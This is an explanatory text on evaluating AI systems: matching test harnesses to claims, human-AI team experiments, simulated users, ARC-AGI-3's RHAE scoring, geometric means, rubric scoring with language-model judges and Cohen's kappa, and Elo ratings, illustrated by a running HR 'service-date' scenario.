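- what it keeps between turns, how much it can keep, and what happens to the rest
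- which tools it has, and whether using them counts as an action
- the limits on actions, time and money, and how many runs reached them
- what happens after an invalid move or a failed request
- which games the evaluator used, how often the model played them, and what it cost
- who built the harness, and which of the games they had seen

The name of a harness cannot replace these details. *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* reports that ARC Prize changed its default prompt in June 2026 to explicitly invite models to carry information forward. Scores from before and after that change come from different set-ups, even if both are labelled "standard".

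A testing policy can also differ from what happened in a particular test. ARC Prize's policy is that no semi-private run can cost more than $10,000, but its published runs of GPT-6 Astra all cost more. The policy also describes the public games as harder than the semi-private ones, whereas *ARC-AGI-3* describes them as easier.

### Choosing the harness from the claim

The evaluator should first write down the claim, then give the system exactly the memory, tools and information that the claim assumes it will have.

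| Claim | Harness |
|---|---|
| Model A learns unfamiliar games better than model B | The same minimal harness for both, then a second test with each developer's recommended settings |
| The new version is better than the old one | The same harness for both, which means testing the old version again if the harness has changed |
| This product will cope with the job | The product's own harness, with the tools and limits it will have at work |
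| The system learns as efficiently as a person | The information and aids that the human players had, including memory of their own reasoning |
| No current system can do this | The best harnesses anyone can build, since a bare interface may hide the ability |
| Visual memory helps | The same model with and without it, and everything else unchanged |

In the service-date arena, a company deciding whether to buy an assistant should test it with that product's own mailbox, file search and memory. If the test harness drops old messages that the real product keeps, the assistant could get the former payroll manager's name from the benefits administrator, lose it an hour later and enter the wrong date. The company would then reject the product because of a fault in the test.

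A researcher comparing two models on the same task should give both the same mailbox and notepad, then repeat the comparison with the settings each developer recommends. If the ranking changes, neither result supports the claim that one model is better at the task in general, and the researcher has to report which harness each model won with.

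## Testing people and AI systems together

An AI system can have the right memory and tools and still be a poor assistant, because the person it works with may leave out an important fact or ignore good advice. To detect these failures, an evaluator needs to include people, or a stand-in for them, in the arena. Every score then depends partly on who those people are, so the evaluator also has to measure what they can do without the system.

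### Four parts for people

A person in an arena can be the system's opponent, partner, user or judge. A partner works on the same task as the system, while a user has a problem and wants the system's help with it.

| Part | Example | What the arena can measure | Error the person brings in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opponent | Someone tries to pass off a false story as true | How the system copes with an adversary who adapts | Careless or unusually skilled players change the win rate |
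| Partner | An HR employee and an assistant work out a service date together | Whether the two coordinate and divide the work sensibly | A strong partner hides the system's mistakes and a weak one adds more |
| User | Someone with a headache asks whether to see a doctor | Whether the system's help leads to a better decision | People describe the same problem differently and may ignore good advice |
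| Judge | A reader compares two letters of refusal | Qualities a program can't easily score, such as tact | Judges disagree, and many prefer long or polished answers |

In the Turing Game, from the *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025), two people and a machine talk to one another. Each person has two roles, identifying the machine and helping the other person identify it, and they win only if both are right. A loss could mean that the machine was convincing or that the two people signalled poorly to each other.

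A model can also replace the human judge. In *Generalizing the Turing Test to Interactive Agents* (Mitropolsky, Neumarker and colleagues, 2026), nine language models each tried to tell a copy of themselves from another model imitating them. The resulting ranking was broadly consistent with standard benchmarks. Using models as judges removes the differences between human judges, but a model that fools other models won't necessarily fool people.

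### People as opponents: GameArena

In *GameArena*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2025) had people play three conversation games with language models. In Akinator, the person thinks of an object and the model can ask up to 20 yes-or-no questions to guess it. In Bluffing, the person makes a claim, such as having been to space, and the model asks up to five questions before deciding whether it's true. In Taboo, the person tries to make the model say a secret word, while the model tries to guess the word without saying it by accident. This game differs from the Clembench game of the same name.

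Hu and colleagues collected 2,240 sessions between July and September 2024. The models won this often:

| Model | Akinator | Bluffing | Taboo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | 67% | 61% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 51% | 60% | 61% |
| GPT-4o | 49% | 58% | 67% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 44% | 44% | 62% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 2% | 0% | 66% |

Mistral Large 2 often failed to commit to a guess, so it lost almost every game that required one. It still came second in Taboo, because a model can win that game by refusing to answer questions. In the other two games, the differences between the top three models are small compared with the variation between the five prompts that Hu and colleagues used.

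To measure more than wins, the researchers replayed each conversation and, after every round, asked the model to list the words or objects it considered likely. In Taboo, win rates put only 4 of the 10 pairs of models in the same order as a separate reasoning test, while a ranking based on the lists matched on 9. The lists are indirect evidence, since the list a model gives afterwards may differ from the one that guided its play.

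Players can also spoil a game by accident. Someone who thinks of a tomato and says it isn't a fruit will mislead the model. Hu and colleagues didn't measure such mistakes, but they did check whether the players' choice of secrets mattered. They compared two hand-picked sets of 50 sessions per game and found similar results.

In a separate study with 100 people, over 70% enjoyed the games, while 45% enjoyed voting on answers in Chatbot Arena. Hu and colleagues also report that 86.9% of their sessions produced usable data, compared with about 4% of Chatbot Arena conversations. That comparison is unfair because Hu and colleagues paid their players, while Chatbot Arena relied on volunteers.

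### Person alone, AI alone, person with AI

A model that beats people at Bluffing may still not help the people who work with it. To find out whether it does, an evaluator needs three conditions, all using the same scenarios: people working alone, the AI system working alone, and people working with the system. The evaluator assigns people at random to the two conditions that involve them. If people could choose, those who are good with computers might choose to work with the AI, and their skill would look like a benefit of the system. Nobody should do the same scenario in both conditions, because they would remember it.

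Suppose that in the service-date arena, people alone find the right date in 60% of runs, the AI alone in 80%, and people working with the AI in 70%.

| Question | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Should the company give its HR staff the AI system? | Pair with person alone | 10 points better |
| Should it add a person to a system that already works alone? | Pair with AI alone | 10 points worse |
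| Do the two achieve more together than either could alone? | Pair with the better of the two | 10 points worse |
| Which is better without the other? | AI alone with person alone | AI 20 points better |

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, uses *human augmentation* to mean that the pair does better than the person alone, and *human-AI synergy* to mean that the pair does better than either the person or the AI alone. The example has augmentation without synergy, so a seller could truthfully advertise that the system makes staff better at the task, even though the system would do better without them.

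The three scores also indicate how well people choose between their own answer and the AI's. A pair that tossed a coin to decide whose answer to use would score 70%, halfway between 60% and 80%. If the two make mistakes independently, at least one is right in 92% of runs (1 − 0.4 × 0.2), so a pair that always recognised the right answer would score that much. In practice the maximum is lower, because some scenarios are hard for both. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) cites a similar real case, in which people scored 55%, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. Tossing a coin would have given 64%, so these people chose somewhat better than chance, but they would have scored higher by always following the AI.

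The company may still have good reason to keep the person. Its rules may require human approval, and a person may catch a rare disaster that would count as only one failure in the success rate. If the person stays, the 80% shows how much room there is to improve the way the two work together.

If each person does one scenario, the evaluator needs about 360 people in each of the two human conditions to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 60% and 70% at the usual 5% significance level.

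The evaluator also has to decide what people and the AI have access to when each is tested alone. People at work have search engines and colleagues, so testing them without these makes the AI look more useful than it is. The AI usually gets the whole scenario when tested alone, but only what the person types when tested as part of a pair. The difference between its results in those two conditions therefore includes the effect of anything the person forgot to mention.

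### Members of the public with a medical question

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports that this difference was large in an experiment with 1,298 UK adults. Each participant read one or two of ten everyday medical scenarios. They chose one of five courses of action, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they had considered. Three doctors had agreed on the right course of action for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

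Bean and colleagues randomly assigned participants to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group. Participants in the control group could use whatever they normally would at home, and they mostly used search engines and trusted websites. Each of the four groups produced 600 responses.

Working alone, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in under 34.5% of cases, and the control group's odds of doing so were 1.76 times as high as theirs. The models alone chose the right course of action in 56.3% of cases. People using them did so in under 44.2%, which was not significantly different from the control group.

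The 60-point gap may be exaggerated. An answer counted as correct if any condition in it matched the doctors' list, so listing more conditions gave more chances to be right, and participants listed only 1.33 on average. The choice of action doesn't have this problem, and the gap there is about 12 points.

Information was lost at several points in the conversations. The models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of them, well below their rate when they read the scenario directly. In 16 of 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read closely, the person's first message left out necessary information. People then had trouble choosing among the models' suggestions. About 34.0% of the conditions the models mentioned were correct, compared with 38.7% of those in people's final answers. The models were also inconsistent. When two people described nearly the same symptoms of bleeding around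 the brain, the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

These results are for 2024 models, and newer ones may ask better questions. Bean and colleagues consider it unclear whether progress on medical benchmarks will help real users. The participants were not ill, so they had no symptoms of their own to describe and less reason to be careful. The researchers registered their plan for the human experiment in advance but added the tests of models alone later.

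### What other experiments have found

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, combined 1,955 results from 420 peer-reviewed papers on people working with generative AI. On average, people with AI scored 0.53 standard deviations above people alone, but 0.35 below the better of the person or the AI working alone.

Only 171 of the 1,955 results come from experiments that also tested the AI alone. The rest can't show whether the person added anything. Those 171 may also be unrepresentative, and the comparison is slightly biased against the pair, because the better of two noisy averages tends to overstate true performance. With 50 results per condition, this bias is at most about 0.08 standard deviations, so it's unlikely to explain the pair's whole shortfall.

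Their 2024 analysis found the same pattern, mostly with older kinds of AI. It also found that the result depends heavily on whether the person or the AI is stronger alone. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), the pair beat the better of the two by 0.46 standard deviations when the person was stronger, and fell short by 0.54 when the AI was stronger. The new analysis finds that people improve most with an AI that is stronger than they are. These findings are compatible. A weak chess player gains a lot from a strong program's advice but still spoils some of its moves, so the pair plays worse than the program would alone. If this pattern holds, synergy will become harder to achieve as AI systems improve, unless people learn when to accept the AI's advice unchanged.

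Vaccaro and colleagues also found better results when people and AI divided the work. Crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks online and are recruited by many evaluators, gained less from AI than other participants did. Both findings are exploratory, since studies that differ in one respect usually differ in others too. AI agents searched for papers and extracted the data, and the researchers checked samples of only 30 papers at each step.

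People and AI systems can, however, do better together than either does alone. *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026) compared people, a language model and the two together at deciding how much stock to order. All three had the recommendations of a conventional ordering algorithm. People who also saw the language model's suggestion scored 0.534, about 10% more than the better of the other two, which scored 0.484. The result is statistically solid for other people facing the same three sequences of customer demand, but three sequences are too few to show that it would hold for most shops.

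### Should evaluators test the team?

Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* that AI research should shift its focus from systems working alone to human-AI teams. They reason that developers improve whatever benchmarks measure, so testing whether an AI can beat a person encourages AI that replaces people. Such tests also give little credit for asking a clarifying question, admitting uncertainty or helping a user learn. The paper cites earlier research in which making an AI more accurate could make the team perform worse, because people found it harder to predict when the AI would be wrong.

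They would reserve tests of AI alone for quick screening, use simulated people while a design is still changing, and save real participants mainly for systems close to release. For a first experiment, they suggest using real problems from open-source software to compare four conditions: a programmer alone, AI alone, the two working at the same time, and the two taking turns. The programmers would also solve problems unaided before and after, to show whether working with the AI had improved or weakened their own skills.

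Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI should not be an imitation game* proposes *centaur evaluations*, in which a person and an AI system solve a task together through a set interface and under a set scoring rule. It describes the performance Y of a team using model i as

$$Y = f_i(K, L)$$

where K is the computing budget and L is the number of minutes of human time. The three conditions are then f(0, L) for the person alone, f(K, 0) for the AI alone and f(K, L) for the team. The formula is a reminder that each score belongs to a particular budget. If pairs in the service-date arena find the right date in 70% of runs with ten minutes of human time and 74% with twelve, each extra minute is worth two percentage points, which a company can weigh against wages. The lab is still preparing its own centaur evaluations.

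"The next Turing tests", an article published in *Science* in August 2026, calls for assessing more than a team's score. *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026), from the Cambridge research centre CHIA, explains the article's three standpoints. Diversity concerns whether a system's particular strengths and weaknesses suit a role. Partnership concerns whether working with AI empowers people or makes them dependent and less skilled over time. Systemicity concerns whether using the AI is good for society. An arena can assess fitness for a role, and it can assess partnership if the evaluator tests the same people again months later, but no single arena can assess the effects on society.

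Paying participants can cost little, although cost is the most common objection to testing teams. Bean and colleagues paid theirs £2.25 each, or about £3,000 in all, far less than it cost to test GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3. The £3,000 doesn't cover the doctors, the researchers' time or the ethics review, and participants with specialist skills would cost far more.

The slowness of studies with human participants is harder to fix. Bean and colleagues finished collecting data in October 2024 and published in February 2026, by which time newer models had replaced the ones they tested. Anyone repeating the experiment also needs new participants. Kulveit and colleagues hope that shared platforms and ready pools of participants will make these studies faster.

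The results also depend on who takes part. Kulveit and colleagues single out people's skill at working with AI and want a good measure of it early on. Random assignment makes the comparison fair by spreading this skill evenly across the conditions, but it doesn't make the participants resemble the people who will use the system, so we may learn little about nurses from a trial with students.

It's plausible that team benchmarks would lead developers to build more helpful AI, but testing this prediction would require a team benchmark that developers compete on.

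### Simulated users

A simulated user is a language model that plays the part of a person. It gets a description of that person and their goals, then talks to the system under test. It costs little to run and can repeat the same scenario a thousand times.

A simulated user must follow its instructions and also behave like a person, and it can do one without the other. *UserProxyBench* (2026) tests only whether it follows instructions. A simulated user may give away information too early, make up facts or end the conversation too soon, which changes the task the system faces. In the service-date arena, for example, if the simulated benefits administrator volunteers that the date in the records looks wrong, the system no longer has to notice the problem itself.

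*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated users with real people on the shopping tasks in τ-Bench, a customer-service test, with GPT-4o as the assistant throughout. When only the model playing the customer changed, the assistant's success rate ranged from 67.0% to 75.9%.

The researchers ran each task five times with a simulated customer and picked three tasks at each level of success, from none out of five to five out of five. They then had people from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria play the customer in these 18 tasks. On the tasks the assistant had always failed in simulation, it succeeded with 30.8% of US participants. On those it had completed three times out of five, it succeeded with only 39.0%.

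Some of this mismatch comes from how the tasks were selected. Five failures on a task may reflect bad luck as well as difficulty, so results on it would probably improve in new runs even with the same simulated customer. The averages over all levels are much closer, at 50% in simulation and 45.2% with US participants.

Selection can't explain the differences between groups, because everyone worked from the same pool of tasks. The assistant succeeded with 50.6% of white participants who spoke Standard American English and 39.4% of Black participants who spoke African American Vernacular English (AAVE). Among AAVE speakers aged 55 and over, it succeeded with 33.4%, though that group had only 22 people. An evaluator who used a single simulated customer would miss these differences.

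The causes of failure differed too. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations of each kind and blamed the assistant alone for 48.9% of the failures with simulated customers but only 24.5% of those with people. In most of the remaining failures with people, the person had made the mistake. Developers who rely on simulation might therefore put too little work into preventing misunderstandings. However, the participants were following written instructions, and real customers are less likely to forget what they want to return.

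Bean and colleagues also repeated their medical experiment with simulated patients. The simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than real people using the same models. They also varied too little. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right course of action or none did. Real people were no more likely to name a relevant condition in the scenarios where simulated patients did so often.

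Simulated users can also be a poor guide to how much people trust AI. *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?* (Wang and Hu, 2026) compares simulated users with people from an earlier experiment, who saw the beginning of an AI's answer and decided whether to rely on it or look the answer up. When the AI sounded unsure about a legal question, 7.3% of people relied on it. A simulated user based on Phi 3.5 did so 69.3% of the time, and one based on Qwen 7B never did. The best model was still off by an average of 22.5 percentage points. Wang and Hu tested only fairly old open models, so current ones may do better.

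*MirrorBench* (2026) cites SimulatorArena, in which simulated users with detailed profiles ranked AI assistants much as people did on mathematics tutoring and document creation. Ranking assistants is easier than predicting their success rates, because an error that affects them all equally doesn't change their order.

Simulated users are good for finding faults in a scenario and comparing early versions of a system. An evaluator who wants to publish a success rate should simulate the user with at least two models, run some scenarios with the kind of people who will use the system, and report how much the results differ.

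### An AI in charge of the game

*Toward a 21st Century Turing Test*, a 2026 proposal, puts an AI system in charge of a game for human players. The criterion is what it calls interpretive intelligence, the capacity to read context, deal with ambiguity and make moral judgements. The games master can have one of four levels of authority, from only evaluating the players to controlling the whole game environment.

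The proposed game, The Machine, has players build something together without knowing what it is for. They delegate tasks to one another and gain status, while the games master controls who knows what. If one player does most of the building and another takes the credit, a games master that only evaluates has to decide what each contribution was worth. One with full control could also tell the other players what happened, or change the rules to prevent it from happening again.

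The abstract describes the framework and the game but reports no results. Researchers have tested simpler versions of the role, such as Clembench's Game Master program and the language model that ran Sirdeshmukh and Wetter's simulated worlds, but neither had to decide what a person deserved.

An evaluator could start by having the three conditions from earlier in this section (a person, an AI system and a person advised by the system) each rule on the same recorded disputes. Experienced games masters would then rate the rulings without knowing who had made them. If the raters disagree widely about what a good ruling is, the criterion needs more work before anyone builds the full game. Recorded disputes can't show whether players would accept a machine's authority or start playing to please it, so testing this would require live games.

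## Scoring a single run

An evaluator needs a rule for converting the record of what a system did during a run into a score, and two reasonable rules can rank the same pair of runs in opposite orders.

### Four ways to score play

The simplest rule counts only the final outcome. In the service-date arena, the system scores 1 if it proposes 1 June 2015 and 0 if it proposes anything else. This is easy to check, but a lucky guess scores the same as careful work, and the rule can't distinguish between systems when nearly all of them fail.

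A progress score gives credit for getting part of the way. Han and colleagues ran GPT-5.6 Sol with their VISTA harness on the 170 browser-game tasks in GameWorld, which reports both kinds of score. The model completed 63.3% of the tasks, but its average progress was 79.3%, so it got an average of about 44% of the way through the tasks it failed. Partial credit makes sense when each step brings the player closer to the goal. That's doubtful in the service-date arena, where a system that has found the merger agreement and the benefits records has done most of the searching but still has the wrong date.

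An efficiency score measures the actions, time or money a system uses to succeed. For example, two systems may both find the right date, one with four messages and the other with twelve.

The last option is a rubric, a list of statements about the run that a judge marks as true or false, such as "the system did not tell the former payroll manager about the sick leave". A rubric can cover conduct that does not show in the final result, but the score depends on the judge.

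### Relative Human Action Efficiency

ARC-AGI-3 combines completion and efficiency in one number, Relative Human Action Efficiency (RHAE, pronounced "ray"). The idea comes from a robotics measure that marks down a successful trip if the robot took a detour. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* compares the system's actions on each level with a human baseline. If people need h actions and the system needs a, a completed level scores

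$$S = \min\left(1.15,\ \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2\right)$$

and an unfinished level scores 0. The score for a game with n levels, of which the system completes the first k, is

$$E = \min\left(\frac{\sum_{l=1}^{k} l}{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l},\ \frac{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l \cdot S_l}{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l}\right)$$

The first term is a ceiling that depends on how many levels the system completed, so fast play on early levels can't make up for missing later ones. The second term is the average of the level scores, weighted by level number. The total score is the plain average over all games.

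Suppose a system plays a game with five levels and fails the last one:

| Level | Human baseline | System's actions | Level score | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 20 | 20 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 20 | 40 | 0.25 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 30 | 60 | 0.25 | 4 | 1 |
| 5 | 40 | Not completed | 0 | 5 | 0 |

The contributions add up to 4.75 out of a possible 15, so the game score is 31.7%. Without squaring, levels 3 and 4 would score 0.5 each and the game score would be 43.3%. If only completion counted, with the same weights, it would be 66.7%. The system completed four of the five levels, so a score of 31.7% does not mean that it solved about a third of the game.

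ARC Prize squares the ratio because it considers half credit too generous for a system that needs twice as many actions as a person. It gives later levels more weight because a system can sometimes get through the first by luck. Both are judgements about what matters, and another evaluator could reasonably choose differently.

Scoring each level separately also changes the score. In the game ls20, GPT-5.6 Sol with VISTA used 1,135 actions in total, against a human baseline of 776. Squaring the ratio of those totals would give 47%, but the official rule gives 75%, because the model was slow on some levels and quick on others. If totals were used, the longest levels would count most toward the score. In one game described in *ARC-AGI-3*, the sixth level takes about ten times as many actions as the first.

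A low RHAE score can come from long solutions or from unfinished levels, so a report should also give the number of levels completed. *OPINE-World* (2026) describes a system that writes a program to simulate each game as it plays. Without the component that helps it choose what to try next, its score on the public games fell from 78.4 to 58.2. Levels completed also fell, from 160 to 126 of 183, so longer solutions alone don't explain the lower score.

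#### Where the cap applies

The cap of 1.15 applies after the ratio is squared, although the published formulas disagree on this. The formula in *ARC-AGI-3* applies the cap before squaring, which would allow a level score of 1.32, but the paper's text gives 115% as the maximum. The official methodology page squares the ratio first and gives a maximum level score of 1.15. Han and colleagues, *Workspace Optimization* (2026) and *Witness* (2026) also apply the cap after squaring.

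The order of capping and squaring matters only when a system beats the human baseline. Suppose a system completes the first four levels of the example game in half the baseline actions but needs 80 actions for the fifth, twice the baseline. It scores 85% with the cap applied after squaring, but would score 96.5% if the cap were applied first.

Because a level can score more than 1, fast levels can make up for a slow one. If the same system completes the fifth level in 47 actions instead of 80, it scores 100% for the game, even though the baseline for that level is 40. ARC Prize's scoring rule is therefore inconsistent with its statement that a score of 100% means matching or beating the baseline on every level.

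The cap also hides differences between very good systems. With VISTA, GPT-5.6 Sol finished one point behind Claude Opus 5, losing that point entirely on ls20, but it used 25% more actions across all the public games (9,126 against 7,302). The human baselines total 17,135 actions. The forum user momom2 objects that the metric can't measure performance above the human level, and these results support that objection. Han and colleagues address the problem by reporting total actions alongside the score.

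### Choosing the human baseline

Squaring makes the score very sensitive to the choice of baseline. Suppose four people complete a level in 30, 34, 44 and 60 actions, and the system takes 50.

| Baseline | Actions | System's level score |
|---|---|---|
| Best player | 30 | 36% |
| Second-best player | 34 | 46% |
| Ordinary median | 39 | 61% |
| Upper median | 44 | 77% |

ARC Prize used the second-best player until 14 April 2026, when, according to its *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026), it switched to the median and raised the cap from 1 to 1.15. With an even number of players, it uses the slower of the two in the middle (the upper median), which is slightly more generous to the system than an ordinary median.

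In another respect the baseline is strict, because it includes only people who completed the level. momom2 also objects to this, and the effect can be large. In ARC Prize's own records, twelve people played the six-level game sp80, but only two completed the last level, so the slower of those two sets its baseline. The middle player completed two levels and could score at most 14.3% for the game, however quickly they played. "Human level" on ARC-AGI-3 therefore means the level of a typical person among those who complete the level, who may be a small minority on hard levels.

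The evaluator also has to choose between first-time and practised players for the human baseline. ARC-AGI-3 uses first-timers because it tests how well a player learns something new. On GameWorld, GPT-5.6 Sol with VISTA scores 63.3%, which is above the novice's 55.3% but below the expert's 77.1%, so whether the model beats the human depends on the baseline. In the service-date arena, a company that wants to know whether an assistant can do an HR employee's work should use experienced HR staff who haven't seen the case. The baseline would be too low with students and too high with staff who had already practised the scenario.

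Other researchers have borrowed the RHAE formula but changed the baseline, so their scores aren't comparable with ARC Prize's. *Witness*, a set of puzzle games, sets the baseline at the average number of actions taken by team members who hadn't seen the rules, and it also reports scores against the shortest possible solution. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) has no human players for its maze tasks. It sets the baseline at 70% of the maximum number of steps and notes that this is not a calibrated human baseline. With a limit of 100 steps, a system that needs all 100 scores 49%, but this score doesn't measure how the system compares with a person.

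A human baseline doesn't define good play. *Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency* (2026) points out that a system can match people's efficiency without understanding the game as they do.

### Putting different games on one scale

Counting actions works for ARC-AGI-3 because all its games use the same kind of action. In AI GameStore, one game may award 12 points for a good performance and another 40,000. Ying and colleagues therefore express each score as a percentage of the median human score for that game. Each of the 106 players tried ten of the 100 games, so each median comes from only about eleven people.

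They then limit each result to between 1 and 10,000 and take the geometric mean, which for three games is the cube root of the product of the scores. If a model scores 100, 100 and 1, the arithmetic mean is 67, which suggests a fairly good player. The geometric mean is 21.5, which better reflects that the model can hardly play one of the games.

Ying and colleagues chose the geometric mean because a few very high scores would otherwise dominate the average. The geometric mean reduces their influence but doesn't remove it. A model that scores 10, 10 and 10,000 on three games has a geometric mean of 100, the same as the median person, although it scores a tenth as much as that person on two of the games.

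The minimum of 1 also affects the result. Some minimum is needed because a single score of zero would make the whole mean zero, but the value 1 is arbitrary. With a minimum of 0.1, scores of 100, 100 and 0 would average 10 instead of 21.5. In the February 2026 results, models scored below 1 on 30–40% of the games. If the best model scored zero on 35 of the 100 games, a minimum of 0.1 would have cut its overall score from 8.5 to 3.8. Evaluators who use a geometric mean should therefore report how many scores were at the minimum.

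### Two runs of the service-date arena

The service-date arena has four indicators. Suppose that in run A, the system finds the former payroll manager, gets the right date from him and asks the HR manager for approval. But it also tells the former payroll manager that one of the workers is on long-term sick leave. In run B, the system asks him about the date and doesn't mention the sick leave. But it distrusts his memory because the benefits records and the consultant agree on a different date, so it proposes the wrong one, 1 January 2018.

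| | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct date | 1 | 0 |
| Right source consulted | 1 | 1 |
| Confidential facts kept | 0 | 1 |
| Approval sought where required | 1 | 1 |
| **Score by outcome alone** | **1** | **0** |
| **Average of the four indicators** | **0.75** | **0.75** |
| **Average, but zero for any breach of confidence** | **0** | **0.75** |

Run A wins under the first rule, the two tie under the second, and run B wins under the third. The record of play is the same each time, but the result depends on how bad the evaluator considers a wrong date compared with a breach of confidence.

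Each view has some merit. All eight workers would lose part of their service because of the wrong date, and the HR manager is unlikely to notice the error, because the records support it. But somebody can correct a date later, while there is no way to make the former payroll manager forget about the illness. The average isn't neutral, because it gives a breach of confidence the same weight as a wrong date. If the date counted double, run A would win by 0.8 to 0.6.

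The zero rule removes all credit for what the system did well in run A. It also ranks run A below a run in which the system did nothing all afternoon, because a system that never opens the benefits records never learns the confidential fact but still gets credit for keeping it secret. An evaluator can avoid both problems by separately reporting breaches as a share of the runs in which the system knew the fact.

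The evaluator has to choose the scoring rule before seeing any results. Otherwise it's too easy to justify whichever rule favours the preferred system, since with runs like A and B one can reasonably argue for either as the winner. Writing down the rule also forces the people who commissioned the test to say what they care about. A hospital and a sales department may well choose different rules for the same arena.

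Sometimes a scoring rule is faulty and has to change. ARC Prize raised its cap after finding that people who easily beat the baseline on almost every level still scored below 100% because of one poor level. It announced and explained the change, and estimated that the new cap and baseline together raised scores by about half a percentage point. That was as much as the best model's entire score in April 2026, though it would be negligible for a strong system. An evaluator who changes a rule should therefore rescore old runs from their records or keep the old and new results separate.

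### Language models as judges

A program can check the date in run A and whether the system asked for approval, but the breach of confidence is harder to check. When the former payroll manager asks whether the worker is all right, the system might answer, "He'd be glad of a visit, now that he's home from hospital." A search for the words "sick leave" would miss this. A human judge would notice it but is slow and expensive, so evaluators often use a language model instead.

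*GUI Agents for Continual Game Generation* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses an AI judge to score PlaytestArena, a test in which AI systems write 200 browser games to order. The judge, GPT-5.5, plays each finished game with mouse and keyboard and checks it against a rubric, which has 7.7 statements on average. The score is the share of statements it marks as passed.

Most of the work goes into making the statements easy to judge. Human experts wrote them, and a second expert checked that each one described a single behaviour, that a player could observe it without seeing the code, and that it followed from the original request. "The spawn rate increases each wave" passes this check, but "the difficulty curve feels right" doesn't. In an office scenario, "did not reveal that the worker was ill" is likewise a better statement than "was discreet".

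#### Checking the judge against people

To test the judging model, Huang and colleagues had three people mark the same rubrics for all 200 games. After practising on three other games, these people played under the same ten-minute limit as the model, without knowing which system had written a game or what the model had decided. The model agreed with people on 87.9% of the statements, and people agreed with one another on 91.4%.

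Such percentages can be misleading, because two judges who mark almost everything as passed will agree most of the time by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each judge passes a statement. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

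Suppose a person and a model each judge the same 100 runs of the service-date arena, and each finds a breach of confidence in ten. They agree on 88 runs, 84 without a breach and 4 with one. By chance, they would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%, so kappa is (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.33. The model missed six of the ten breaches that the person found, despite the 88% agreement. If both had found a breach in half the runs, chance agreement would be 50%, and the same 88% would give a kappa of 0.76.

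In PlaytestArena, kappa was 0.66 between the model and people and 0.68 between people, so by this measure the model agreed with people almost as well as they agreed with one another. The gap is larger in the raw disagreement rates. The model's verdicts differed from people's on 12.1% of the statements, about 40% more often than people's verdicts differed from one another (8.6%). The two comparisons can differ this much because kappa also depends on how each judge's verdicts divide between pass and fail.

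Some errors cancel out when the evaluator averages over a whole game. The model's scores for the games had a correlation of 0.89 with people's scores, compared with 0.93 between people.

A judge can also fail for reasons unrelated to the rubric. Huang and colleagues reviewed 50 of GPT-5.5's play sessions and found that it had understood and properly played the game in 46. In one kind of failure, it missed a small, faint button and concluded that the game couldn't start, so the game lost points.

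#### Changing the judge

Huang and colleagues also had Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash judge the same games, which GPT-5.4 had written using three methods. All three judges ranked the methods in the same order, but their scores for a method differed by up to 4.6 points (the best method got 70.8% from Opus 4.8 and 75.4% from Gemini). The methods were at least 12 points apart whichever model judged them, so the ranking is reliable. But a difference of two or three points between systems judged by different models means very little.

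This check doesn't show whether a judge favours models from its own company, because GPT-5.4 wrote all the games in it. In the main results, where GPT-5.5 was the judge, GPT-5.4 scored 72.3% with the best method and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 71.1%. A slight preference by the judge for its own model family could account for that difference.

For the service-date arena, an evaluator could have two HR employees independently mark a sample of runs and compare the judge model's marks with each of theirs. Breaches may be rare, so the sample should include extra runs that contain them, written by hand if necessary. The evaluator should then report how many breaches the model caught and how many it reported wrongly, because kappa changes with the share of breaches in the sample. If the evaluator rewrites the model's instructions to improve agreement, the final figures have to come from runs that weren't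 used in the rewriting. The evaluator should also repeat the check for each new version of the judge.

The scoring rule determines how much the remaining errors affect a score. If the model wrongly reports a breach in run B, the run loses 0.25 under the simple average but its entire 0.75 under the zero rule. Evaluators who use the zero rule should have a person confirm each reported breach before the run gets a zero, and read a sample of the runs the model passed.

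## Ranking systems from matches

Every system in the service-date arena faces the same task, so an evaluator can compare scores directly, but the result of a match also depends on the opponent. If one model wins 12 of 20 negotiations against a strong opponent and another wins 15 of 20 against a weak one, an evaluator can't tell from the win counts which model negotiates better. Rating systems adjust for each opponent's strength and place all players on one scale.

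### From results to ratings

The best-known system is Elo, which Arpad Elo devised for chess. It predicts A's expected score against B from their ratings, R_A and R_B:

$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

A win counts as 1, a draw as half and a loss as 0. If A is rated 100 points above B, A's expected score is 1/(1 + 10^(−100/400)), or 64%. A lead of 200 points gives 76%, and 400 points gives 91%. These predictions depend only on the difference between the ratings, so adding 1,000 points to every rating changes none of them. Evaluators therefore have to fix the scale by convention, for example by setting the weakest player to 0.

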